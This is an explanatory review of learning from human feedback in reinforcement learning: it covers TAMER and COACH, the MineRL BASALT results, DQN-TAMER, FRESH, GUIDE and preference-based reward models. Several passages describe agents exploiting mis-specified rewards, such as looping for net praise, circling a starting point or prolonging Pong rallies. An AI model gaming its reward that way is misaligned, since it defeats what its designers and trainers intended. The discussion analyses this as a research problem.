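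A credit window that favoured the latest action would probably have reduced the looping. Arumugam and colleagues chose the window and the other settings by informal tuning, and they report results for only one combination.

Linear COACH received the encoder's 100 numbers instead of raw pixels, so its test was fairer in that respect than the test of linear TAMER on Bowling. Linear COACH's failure still doesn't show that a linear policy is too simple for these tasks, because Deep COACH also had a replay buffer, an entropy term and a more sophisticated method of adjusting its weights.

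The trial had five runs of one task and three of the other, so a single bad session could change the outcome of the comparison. It shows that an expert can teach Deep COACH simple behaviour from images with very few feedback signals, but it is much weaker evidence that Deep COACH is better than Deep TAMER.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would use trainers who don't know how the algorithms work, and either assign them to an algorithm at random or have each person train both in a random order. Trainers differ so much that even the nine people who trained Deep TAMER for Warnell and colleagues would be a small group. Researchers would need to put equal effort into tuning each algorithm's settings, including its learning rate, use of stored feedback and assumed delay, and fix them before the main study. They would also need several tasks, because a wide credit window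 makes it harder to learn tasks with opposite turns, and a narrow one makes it harder to learn tasks with late outcomes.

Arumugam and colleagues recommend a study with non-expert trainers that measures how easy each algorithm is to train and how satisfied people are with it, as well as task performance. If half the trainers give up on an agent, it may not be the better choice even if it learns slightly faster.

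Nobody appears to have published a study comparing COACH and TAMER in Minecraft. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2021 survey, still considered it unclear how COACH compares with other versions of TAMER. Karalus and Lindner declined to make an in-depth comparison because the two methods are meant for different types of feedback. This makes a fair comparison difficult, since telling people how to give feedback can favour one of the algorithms. The solution is probably to give everyone the same neutral instructions and test both algorithms on whatever feedback people give.

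Shah and colleagues ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning ten times each in a 10 by 10 grid, with feedback in the form of rewards, labels or advantages. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER had difficulty with rewards and advantages. The conditions were the same for every algorithm, but the feedback came from formulas rather than people, and the agents didn't have to learn from images. *CREW* (2024) recruited 50 human trainers, but they all trained a version of Deep TAMER rather than COACH.

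### BASALT: tasks that only a person can judge

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 compared complete agents, not just learning algorithms. Each task came with a short description in English and no reward function. The table shows the time limits from 2022 and how long experienced players took on average.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Average for people |
|---|---|---|---|
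| Find a cave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it | 3 min | 60 s |
| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then end the episode with a scenic view of it | 5 min | 84 s |
| Build an animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of the same kind beside a village house, without harming the village | 5 min | 119 s |
| Build a village house | Build a house in the local style, in a sensible place, and give a tour of it | 12 min | 391 s |

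In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain that the organisers chose tasks for which a reward function is too hard to write, to reflect a common real-world situation. For example, a program can check whether there is water on a hillside, but not whether the waterfall is beautiful.

People therefore judged the results. A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better one, or called a draw. The organisers turned thousands of these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. They then rescaled the ratings for each task:

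score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is an agent's rating, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the ratings for that task. For example, if the ratings are 20, 22 and 27, μ is 23 and σ is about 2.9, so the best agent scores about 1.4. The denominator is at least 1, so that tiny differences don't look large when all the agents behave alike. The final score is the average over the four tasks.

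These scores are relative to the other entries that year, so a 0.7 in one year can't be compared with a 0.7 in another. Small differences within a year don't mean much either. Shah, Wang and colleagues think judging the 2021 entries again might have changed the order of the top three.

Teams in the competition could use any method, and their programs could collect human feedback during training. To check the leading entries, the organisers retrained the agents with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback, which teams could divide among the tasks as they liked. Ten hours is 40 times the length of a session in the Bowling experiment.

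### How the winning agents worked

In 2021, none of the top teams used live feedback. KAIROS, whose members included Nicholas Waytowich, one of the creators of Deep TAMER, won first prize. The team trained one network on about 82,000 human-labelled images to recognise what was in the agent's view, such as a cave, a mountain or an animal. Another network learned to navigate by imitating human players. Hand-written rules decided when to switch between behaviours and carried out most of the other actions. To find a cave, for example, the agent wandered until the first network detected with high confidence that the agent was inside one, and a script then ended the episode by throwing a snowball.

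KAIROS won largely because of its waterfalls:

| Task, 2021 | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Make a waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Build an animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| Build a village house | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

Obsidian, the runner-up, relied on demonstrations and used the same method for every task. Its agent learned action values that explained what the human players did, and also practised in the game. A network with a memory helped the agent stay near a waterfall after building it, which often determined whether it succeeded.

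NotYourRL came closest to using evaluative feedback. The team planned to have people compare clips of the agent's behaviour and to train a reward model on their choices. It ran out of time and used rules instead, which ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these preferences correctly in every task, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted an agent trained only on demonstrations.

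No person made the comparisons, so this did not test human feedback. It does show that a feedback model can predict its labels well and still be of little use to an agent. A skilled player may be easy to tell from a random one without knowing the task. Shah, Wang and colleagues suggest that real human judgements would probably have worked better.

The 2022 competition gave every team Video PreTraining (VPT), a model pre-trained to imitate people using a large collection of gameplay videos. A program had labeled the videos with the keys the players probably pressed. Agents based on VPT could already walk around and explore. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the entries differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted.

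The winner, GoUp, used VPT to move around and other networks, trained on about 26,000 images the team had labelled, to spot caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts handled the remaining steps, including building the house pillar by pillar and wall by wall. UniTeam, in second place, searched the demonstrations for the moment most like the current one and copied what the person did next. The agent searched again when the two situations differed too much, or after 128 steps (about six seconds). Voggite, in third place, improved on the organisers' imitation method by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as emptying the bucket.

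KAIROS entered again with a very different agent. While it trained, people compared videos of its attempts, and it learned from these comparisons as well as from demonstrations. One of the advisers chose it for a research prize, but it came ninth, slightly below the organisers' baseline.

| Entry | Average score | Demonstrations | VPT | Hand-written rules | Live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
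| KAIROS, first in 2021 | 0.67 | For navigation | No | Most behaviour | No |
| obsidian, second in 2021 | 0.61 | Yes | No | Very few | No |
| NotYourRL, third in 2021 | 0.55 | Yes | No | Few | No |
| GoUp, first in 2022 | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | Most behaviour | No |
| UniTeam, second in 2022 | 0.13 | Yes | Yes | Few | No |
| voggite, third in 2022 | 0.06 | Yes | Yes | Some | No |
| KAIROS, ninth in 2022 | −0.36 | Yes | Yes | Few | Comparisons |

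All six entries that finished in the top three over the two years used demonstrations, and both winners relied mostly on hand-written rules. Live feedback may still help with such tasks. Only a few teams tried it, and the 2022 KAIROS agent combined several new components, any of which could have hurt its performance.

The competition also made live feedback less attractive than it might be elsewhere. Teams received demonstrations when they entered, but those that wanted live feedback had to build an interface and find people to test it with. Shah, Wang and colleagues point out that without a reward function, teams found it hard to tell whether a change had helped. This made a script with a visible effect a safer choice.

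### How the agents compared with people

Two expert players performed the tasks in the same worlds as the agents to provide a standard for the 2022 entries. They scored 2.43 and 2.17, compared with 0.73 for GoUp, −0.32 for the organisers' baseline and −1.35 for an agent that acted at random. GoUp's score was closer to the baseline's than to either player's. Its best result was 1.21, on the waterfall task, while neither player scored below 1.94 on any task.

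*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes the judgements and 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks. Sixty-five people recruited through Mechanical Turk spent 273 hours making the dataset's 3,049 comparisons. They had to pass a quiz about Minecraft and justify every choice, and the organisers discarded another 417 answers as careless. Judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021 and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The drop could reflect better agents, different judges or both.

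The judges also answered more specific questions, and their answers showed weaknesses that can't be seen in a single score. GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did, but chose poor locations and took poor pictures. It was reasonably good at reaching places likely to have caves, but often failed to find one, perhaps because its cave detector worked poorly. No learning agent beat the human players on any of these questions.

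A trainer could offer this kind of detail during learning. For example, a person can object to a waterfall's dull location without objecting to the waterfall itself. In BASALT, people made thousands of such judgements, but only after the agents had finished learning.

*BEDD* also sets rules for future comparisons, because earlier claims of success in Minecraft often relied on shortcuts. Some agents could read the game's internal data, for example, and others played a simplified version. Under the rules, agents may use only the screen image, nobody may modify the environment, any simplification of the actions must apply to every method, and people must judge the final results in a fixed set of worlds.

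### Minecraft agents in 2025 and 2026

Agents have since become far more capable, mostly by learning from recorded play or by using large language models. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns to simulate Minecraft from recordings and then practises in that simulation. It pursues diamonds without playing the real game during training. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes a model pre-trained on internet video that can pursue goals given to it only after training.

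In October 2026, a team of four agents beat Minecraft by killing the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of its main storyline. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told the agents only to do this and placed them in a random world on Easy difficulty. The agents controlled their players by writing 2,783 programs and coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. They died 605 times and took 27 hours and 14 minutes, nearly half of which they spent destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon.

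The agents used Mineflayer, a library that gives programs direct access to the game. *BEDD*'s rules would not allow this access, and it makes the result hard to compare with that of an agent that plays from the screen. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such access matters. It gave four language-model agents 29 tasks, including survival challenges, mazes and obstacle courses. In one setting, the agents had only screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse. In another, basic tools described their surroundings in text and carried out simple actions such as mining a block. The most powerful tools automated whole routines, including finding a path and fighting the dragon. The table gives average scores out of 100 with the game running in real time.

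| Agent | Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | Basic tools | Powerful tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17.0 | 35.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.2 | 27.8 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 9.2 | 21.1 | 41.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.3 | 22.3 | 39.3 |

No agent completed any of the 29 tasks from screenshots alone. Xie and colleagues gave the agents more time to think by running the survival challenges at half and quarter speed, and by pausing the game between actions, but the agents still didn't complete any of them from screenshots. Claude Opus 5.5 did kill the dragon in one run, with the powerful tools and the game paused between actions.

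GPT-6 Astra scored low mostly because it tends to give up early. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models could find their way through Minecraft copies of real places, such as Midtown Manhattan and Buckingham Palace, and GPT-6 Astra did best. It completed 85.6% of 180 routes, compared with 73.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 23.9% for the best open-weight model. These agents also saw the game through screenshots, but they could write short programs to control their movements, and there were no monsters. Deep COACH needed a session of training to learn a much easier task, walking to a gold block in an empty room.

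None of these agents learned Minecraft from a trainer who watched them play. The researchers who ran the Gemini team could follow the game on a live dashboard and pause or stop it, but they never intervened. Live feedback might help with some of the failures in *LiveCraft*. Agents missed the first jumps of an obstacle course, and in a combat game some never worked out how to start the fight. A person watching would notice both problems within seconds, but whether praise and criticism would fix them is untested.

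The new tests also leave out the human judgment that made BASALT difficult. A program decides whether a task is complete, for example by checking that the dragon is dead or that the player has reached the right spot. The tests therefore can't show whether a 2026 agent would build a waterfall that people find as beautiful as a human player's.

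## Adding human feedback to a task reward

Deep TAMER and Deep COACH learn only from the trainer's feedback, even in games with a score. This works for tasks that only a person can judge, but it wastes information when a task reward exists. The task reward is often sparse but accurate, while a trainer gives frequent feedback that is sometimes wrong. An agent that learns from both can also keep improving after the trainer has left.

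### Three ways to combine the signals

An agent can add the feedback to the task reward and maximise the total, which is called reward shaping. It can also train a separate learner on each signal and average their policies. A third option is to use feedback only to guide exploration. The trainer influences which actions the agent tries, and this influence fades to zero over time, but the agent learns the value of each action from the task reward alone.

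The choice matters most when the trainer is wrong. At the fork in the first section, turning left had an action value of 9 and turning right 4. Suppose a mistaken trainer gives −3 for left and +3 for right.

| Method | Result at the fork |
|---|---|
| Add the signals | Left is now worth 6 and right 7, so the agent turns right |
| Average two policies | If the task-reward learner turns left 90% of the time and the feedback learner turns right 90% of the time, equal weights give left and right 50% each |
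| Guide exploration | The agent tries right more often at first, but finds that left is worth more and settles on it |

Guiding exploration is the safest of these methods when the task reward is accurate, but the agent eventually ignores anything the trainer wanted that the task reward doesn't measure.

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals* (2010), Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining a task reward with a feedback model that the agent had already learned. Agents that used both signals performed better than agents that used only one, during training and at the end of it. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues still considered how best to combine the two signals an open question.

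### When an added reward is harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what kind of extra reward an agent can safely add. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ must have the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the potential function Φ gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how near it is to the goal. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back.

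In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of positions leading to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. A designer might add 3 to the reward for each step toward the goal, or use a potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next.

| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Both |
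|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Plus 3 for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Plus the change in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

The simple bonus rewards the agent for going back and forth, so it has no reason to reach the goal, whereas the potential leaves the total reward for going back and forth unchanged. Klassen also cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

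The potential works because the added rewards cancel. Over two steps, they come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle state's potential cancels, as would that of every intermediate state on a longer path. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. No choice of actions can change the first, and discounting shrinks the last towards zero. If the task ends, designers usually set the potential of its final states to zero. Every action value in a state s then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

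Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so using it safely requires further knowledge of the task.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly the agent finds it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials based on distance or on intermediate goals can make learning much faster. According to Bahrpeyma, later researchers also found settings where a potential substantially worsened performance.

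Raw human feedback generally doesn't have the required form. The formula contains no action, so two actions that lead from one state to the same next state must earn the same bonus, but a trainer may praise one and criticise the other. Criticism for moving back must also cancel the praise for moving forward, and most trainers don't criticise that much. In the maze experiment described earlier, 35 of 42 trainers gave feedback that the agent could exploit by repeating a loop for a net gain.

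Trainers' changing standards are less of an obstacle. As Bahrpeyma explains, Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change during training, as long as the agent uses the old version for the state it leaves and the new version for the state it enters.

Bahrpeyma describes a 2015 attempt by Harutyunyan and colleagues to convert any feedback into a potential automatically. They trained a second value function on arbitrary advice and used it as the potential. They claimed that this preserved the best policy, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it could change it, and that correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit in their tests. Their alternative, PIES, leaves the reward unchanged. It uses advice only to choose actions and gradually stops using it, so under the method's assumptions even misleading advice can't prevent the agent from eventually learning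 the best policy.

### DQN-TAMER: two learners and one choice

The agent built by Arakawa and colleagues trains two networks in parallel. One is a DQN, which learns action values Q from the task reward. The other is a Deep TAMER feedback model H. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value of

α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a)

and occasionally acts at random. Both weights start at 1. At every step, the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. As α_h approaches zero, the agent turns into an ordinary DQN.

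DQN-TAMER weights its networks' estimates and then picks one action, although the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes this as a weighted average of two policies. Feedback is not used to calculate Q. It affects the DQN only by changing which experience the DQN learns from, so in the long run DQN-TAMER uses feedback to guide exploration.

Equal weights don't give the two signals equal influence. In Arakawa and colleagues' maze, the task reward is −0.01 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal. Ignoring discounting, a step towards the goal is worth 0.02 more than a step away, which adds two moves. The trainer gives these steps +1 and −1, a difference of 2. A feedback model that had learned this difference would outweigh the task reward a hundredfold at first, and the two would balance only after about 46,000 steps. In Taxi, their second task, the reward is −1 for each step, so the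 signals balance from the start. Designers therefore need to consider the size of the task reward when they choose the weights.

The main experiments used simulated trainers and averaged 30 runs, leaving out extreme results. In the Taxi task, the agent had to pick up a passenger in a 5 by 5 grid and deliver her to another position. The simulated trainer praised moves that reduced the distance to the passenger or, after the pickup, to the destination.

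Arakawa and colleagues also ended the trainer's feedback after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then stopped improving because it learned only from feedback. DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the task reward and outperformed Deep TAMER, a plain DQN, and a DQN that added the feedback to its reward. This held in Taxi and in the maze, including a version of the maze in which the agent saw only the eight squares around it.

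The 2021 survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes the improvement as slight and expresses doubt that the simulated feedback represents people well, because it lacks real trainers' shifting standards and bias towards praise. The simulated trainer also ignored walls when measuring distance, so it would have punished a necessary detour, which a person looking at the maze would probably not do.

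A real person gave feedback only in a demonstration, using facial expressions to train a small robot car in a physical maze. A camera system scored happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. It misread about 15% of expressions, but Arakawa and colleagues report that the car still learned the maze efficiently. They did not compare the car with one that had no trainer, so it is unclear how much the feedback helped.

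### FRESH: rewards from labelled recordings

In FRESH, by Xiao and colleagues, a person labels recordings of the agent's play, so she doesn't have to keep up with the game as a live trainer does. Every 30 episodes, the system shows her a stored game, slowed down if necessary. She marks actions and screens as good or bad, says she isn't sure, or skips the rest.

A feedback network learns from the labels. It has ten branches that predict the best action and ten that predict whether a screen is good. Each branch starts with different random parameters and trains on a different sample of the labels, so the branches tend to disagree when the network is on unfamiliar ground. FRESH ignores predictions with too much disagreement, which removes about 3% of those for actions and 15% of those for screens. The agent, a version of DQN, then receives

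reward = task reward + 0.2 × A + 0.1 × S

where A is 1 if the agent took the predicted best action, and S is 1 if the next screen looks good. Otherwise they are 0.

The bonuses are never negative, so an agent may be able to collect them by going round in circles. Xiao and colleagues had this problem early in training, when the feedback network had been trained on too few varied labels. They added a penalty for steps on which the screen hardly changed, and this worked well in their tests. However, the penalty does not penalize an agent that travels around a larger loop.

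They suggest turning the network's output into a potential, which would prevent the agent from collecting extra reward by repeating a loop. The simplest way would be to use the predicted quality of a screen as its potential, but their results suggest this would discard most of the useful information. In Bowling, the agent did not learn to score well from labels on screens alone, while labels on actions alone worked almost as well as both.

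Xiao and colleagues tested FRESH on two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing, with five runs each. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and the game shows how many were passed only at the end. A person gave 500 labels on random play for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing before the agent started to learn, then added more during training.

FRESH averaged 187 in Bowling, 21% above a human expert's average. In Skiing it averaged −4,400, about the same as the expert, and did better than an agent that simply took the feedback network's predicted best action. Learning from the combined reward therefore worked better than relying on the trainer's labels alone.

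The person marked about five times as many things bad as good, whereas most live trainers give more praise than criticism. This may be because she labelled a lot of random play, which contains little to praise. Someone labelling a recording may also mark mistakes that a live trainer would ignore. Xiao and colleagues describe her only as an operator who understands the game and needn't be an expert, so the results don't show how well FRESH would work with a range of people.

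### GUIDE: a score at every step

GUIDE also adds feedback to the task reward, but its trainer scores every step live by hovering a mouse. Its designers, Zhang and colleagues, argue that hovering distracts her less than choosing buttons, and that a graded score can express mild approval as well as strong approval. After a correction for her reaction time, the system computes

reward = trainer's score + task reward

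DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions, learns from the total reward with a discount factor of 0.99. Because the score is just another reward, GUIDE could use a different reinforcement learning method without other changes.

While the trainer scores the agent, another network learns to predict her score from the state and the action. It trains on four out of every five attempts, and the fifth is used to check whether it is learning a general pattern or memorising. After ten minutes the trainer leaves, and this network supplies the scores for another ten. Deep TAMER uses a similar feedback model, but its agent considers only the predicted score for the current step, while this agent also adds up the predictions for future steps.

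Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE on three tasks. In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze and can see only the parts it has already explored. In 1v1 Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch a scripted opponent that runs away when the agent comes close. These two tasks give a reward of +10 for success and −1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 15 seconds. The agent chooses where to go next, and a separate program plans the path there.

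The third task was a modified version of Bowling. The agent made one decision per roll, choosing where the ball started, when it curved and in which direction. It then received a reward equal to the number of pins it knocked down.

Fifty participants each trained agents for ten minutes per task. Zhang and colleagues tested the agents regularly during training, using 100 unseen episodes each time for the two maze tasks. On those tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than DDPG's without feedback, and up to 50 points higher than that of c-Deep TAMER, a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions. The 50-point figure may apply only to the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests, because the largest gap reported for the average of all 50 trainers is 40 points. GUIDE also matched the success rates of the learners without feedback in half the training time.

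In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well, with GUIDE slightly ahead of DDPG. This is probably because the task reward was no longer sparse, so the agent learned the value of each decision straight away and the trainer's feedback added little. Feedback could help more in the original Atari game, which has many decisions per roll and delayed points for strikes.

For the two maze tasks, Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on a hand-designed dense reward, a formula that rewarded exploration until the target came into view and then rewarded getting closer. They treat these agents' performance as an upper bound for GUIDE, since the formula makes no mistakes and reacts without delay. Agents trained by the 15 people with the best test scores came closer to this bound than the average agent did. A person could notice a useful tactic that the formula misses, so the bound isn't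 strict. These results show how a trainer compares with a good formula on tasks where an expert can write one, though GUIDE would be most useful where no one can write such a formula.

### Does approval make the agent slow?

GUIDE calls its method interactive reward shaping and cites Ng and colleagues, whose guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged requires the added reward to be a difference in potential. The trainer's score is not such a difference, so adding it could change which policy is best.

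Suppose that full approval adds +1 to the reward for a step. In the maze tasks, this cancels the −1 penalty for each step, so extra steps have a net reward of 0 while the trainer fully approves. Discounting is then the only incentive to reach the goal sooner. The table shows the total discounted reward for reaching the goal in 5 or 10 steps.

| Steps taken | Task reward only | With full approval at every step |
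|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 9.6 |
| 10 | −0.4 | 9.1 |
| Loss from taking 5 extra steps | 5.1 | 0.5 |

Approval removes about nine tenths of the penalty for taking twice as long. The agent still does better by reaching the goal than by wandering, since the goal gives a reward of 10 and wandering gives no net reward. But if approval were worth 1.1 per step, an endless walk would be worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, about as much as reaching the goal. The 15-second limit would reduce this incentive to wander by preventing endless walks.

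The results show no clear sign of dawdling. An agent that wasted much time would often have failed to reach the target within 15 seconds, but GUIDE's agents succeeded more often than DDPG's. Trainers could also give lower scores when an agent wandered. Mild dawdling could still have gone unnoticed, because the success rate does not distinguish slow successes from quick ones. Comparing how long successful episodes took would help to show whether agents dawdled.

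Zhang and colleagues' analysis of exploration is also evidence against serious dawdling. In Find Treasure, they measured how much of the maze the agent had uncovered by each step, averaged over ten episodes. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents uncovered the maze faster than DDPG's, and they stayed ahead during the first ten minutes. Later in training, the two explored at about the same rate. This suggests that trainers mainly helped the agent learn to search sooner. However, the GUIDE agents all came from the 15 people with the best test scores, so an average trainer might have made less difference. The comparison also included only five DDPG runs.

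### What GUIDE's comparisons can and can't separate

The comparison with DDPG is the more informative of the two because both agents used the same learning method and task reward, and only GUIDE had feedback. The gain of up to 30 points is therefore reasonable evidence that feedback helped.

The larger gap between GUIDE and c-Deep TAMER is harder to interpret, because c-Deep TAMER did not receive the task reward of +10 for reaching the target and −1 for each step. The gap therefore reflects both this extra signal and GUIDE's way of using feedback. c-Deep TAMER was also myopic, and its trainers gave discrete signals instead of graded scores. Any of these differences could account for part of the 50 points.

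Zhang and colleagues argue that it is hard to include a task reward when an algorithm treats feedback as a value. But DQN-TAMER did this in 2018 by keeping separate estimates for the task reward and the feedback. A version of it for continuous actions would have been a fairer baseline. Running GUIDE without the task reward would also have shown how much of its success came from the trainer's scores alone.

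The contribution of the network that replaces the trainer is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which it gives sensible scores for unseen play. They did not compare the agent trained with this network to one that spent the second ten minutes learning from the task reward alone, so the agent might have improved just as much without the network.

Like Deep TAMER's replay buffer, the network mixes old scores with newer ones, though the trainer may have become stricter in between. *Pref-GUIDE* tries to avoid this problem.

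## Comparing clips of behaviour instead of scoring them

A trainer who becomes stricter during a session changes what her scores mean. Imagine an agent that has to search a maze. At first the trainer gives +0.6 when it explores new ground and +0.3 when it retraces its steps. Later she expects more and gives 0 and −0.3. She prefers exploring by the same margin throughout, but the agent does most of its exploring late in the session. If 90% of the exploring comes after she changes her standard and 90% of the retracing comes before, the average scores are:

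- exploring: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.06
- retracing: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.24

A feedback model trained on these scores would learn to prefer retracing. If she instead compared a clip of retracing with a clip of exploring, she would choose exploring at any point in the session, because she would judge both clips by the same standard.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, though the paper gives no measurements of this. Even when the feedback came from a program that knew the true task reward instead of from people, agents controlling simulated robots learned much better from comparisons than from each clip's exact total reward. This was probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari games,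 neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

A comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is, so it carries less information than two reliable scores. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), robots learned significantly better when people could show the strength of a preference on a slider, though people found a plain choice slightly easier. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that choices can also be ambiguous and noisy. If one robot is faster and the other more careful, the choice alone doesn't show which quality decided it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by having people record their reasons as well.

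### From choices to rewards

An agent can't maximise a list of choices, so these methods first train a reward model, a network that gives every step a reward. The rewards should explain the choices, meaning that people should usually prefer the clip with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, makes this precise. If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers A is

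P = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If the predicted rewards total 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Training minimises the loss −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. The loss is 0.31 if she chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B, in which case training shifts reward from the steps in A to the steps in B. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

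Totals of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts who will win. Using only differences removes the effect of a rater's generally strict or generous mood, but it also leaves comparisons unable to determine where zero lies. Adding 1 to the reward for every step would leave all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but in a task that ends at a goal, it could make the agent avoid finishing, as surplus praise did in Knox and Stone's maze. Christiano and colleagues removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour because such endings would have given away information about the task. As a result, their agents didn't face this problem.

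### Comparisons while the agent learns

Three processes run at the same time in the 2017 method:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour. A person chooses the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
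3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

The system trains three reward models on different samples of the answers, and asks people to compare the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differ most. This was meant to save human effort, but in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The system also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, one careless answer about two very different clips could badly distort the rewards.

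Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agent. Most of the feedback came from contractors who did not know the algorithm. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as agents that learned from the true reward. For Atari, people made 5,500 comparisons per game while the agent played for 50 million steps. The clips people compared covered about 0.5% of those steps.

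The Atari results were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one that learned from the true reward with a similar algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In most of the games, agents trained on human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer comparisons from a program that knew the score. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run. The contractors also had written guidance on what counted as good behaviour, such as moving the robot's centre to the right, so the researchers had already put much of the reward function into words.

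The method is more useful when nobody has written a reward function for the task. The researchers themselves taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

Comparisons worked best when people made them throughout training. In one test on Pong, the agent learned only from comparisons collected at the start. It sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had not been trained on this kind of play, and nobody was making new comparisons to mark it as bad.

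### Getting more from each comparison

At the start of training, an agent moves at random, and a person can learn little by comparing two clips of a robot twitching on the floor. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the agent explore before asking for any feedback. During this phase its reward is

r = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th nearest state to s among those it has already visited. The reward is high when the agent reaches a state unlike most of its experience, so it learns to produce varied movements that a person can tell apart.

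PEBBLE's other improvement is to reuse stored experience. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn mainly from fresh experience, partly because stored rewards go out of date as the reward model changes. PEBBLE keeps a replay buffer and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can learn from old behaviour using current rewards. This doesn't fully solve the problem of a trainer who changes her mind, because her old comparisons still help to train the reward model.

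With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well on three simulated walking and running tasks as the same learner trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues' version of the 2017 method did worse than its own learner trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. On a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. Robot arms needed much more feedback, and those tests used between 2,500 and 50,000 comparisons depending on the task.

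A simulated trainer that knew the true reward made all these comparisons. Real people would probably do worse, but perhaps not by much. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested another comparison method on recorded behaviour. The method's average score was 78.6 with a simulated trainer and 75.5 with people. The largest drop on a single dataset was from 108.1 to 90.8.

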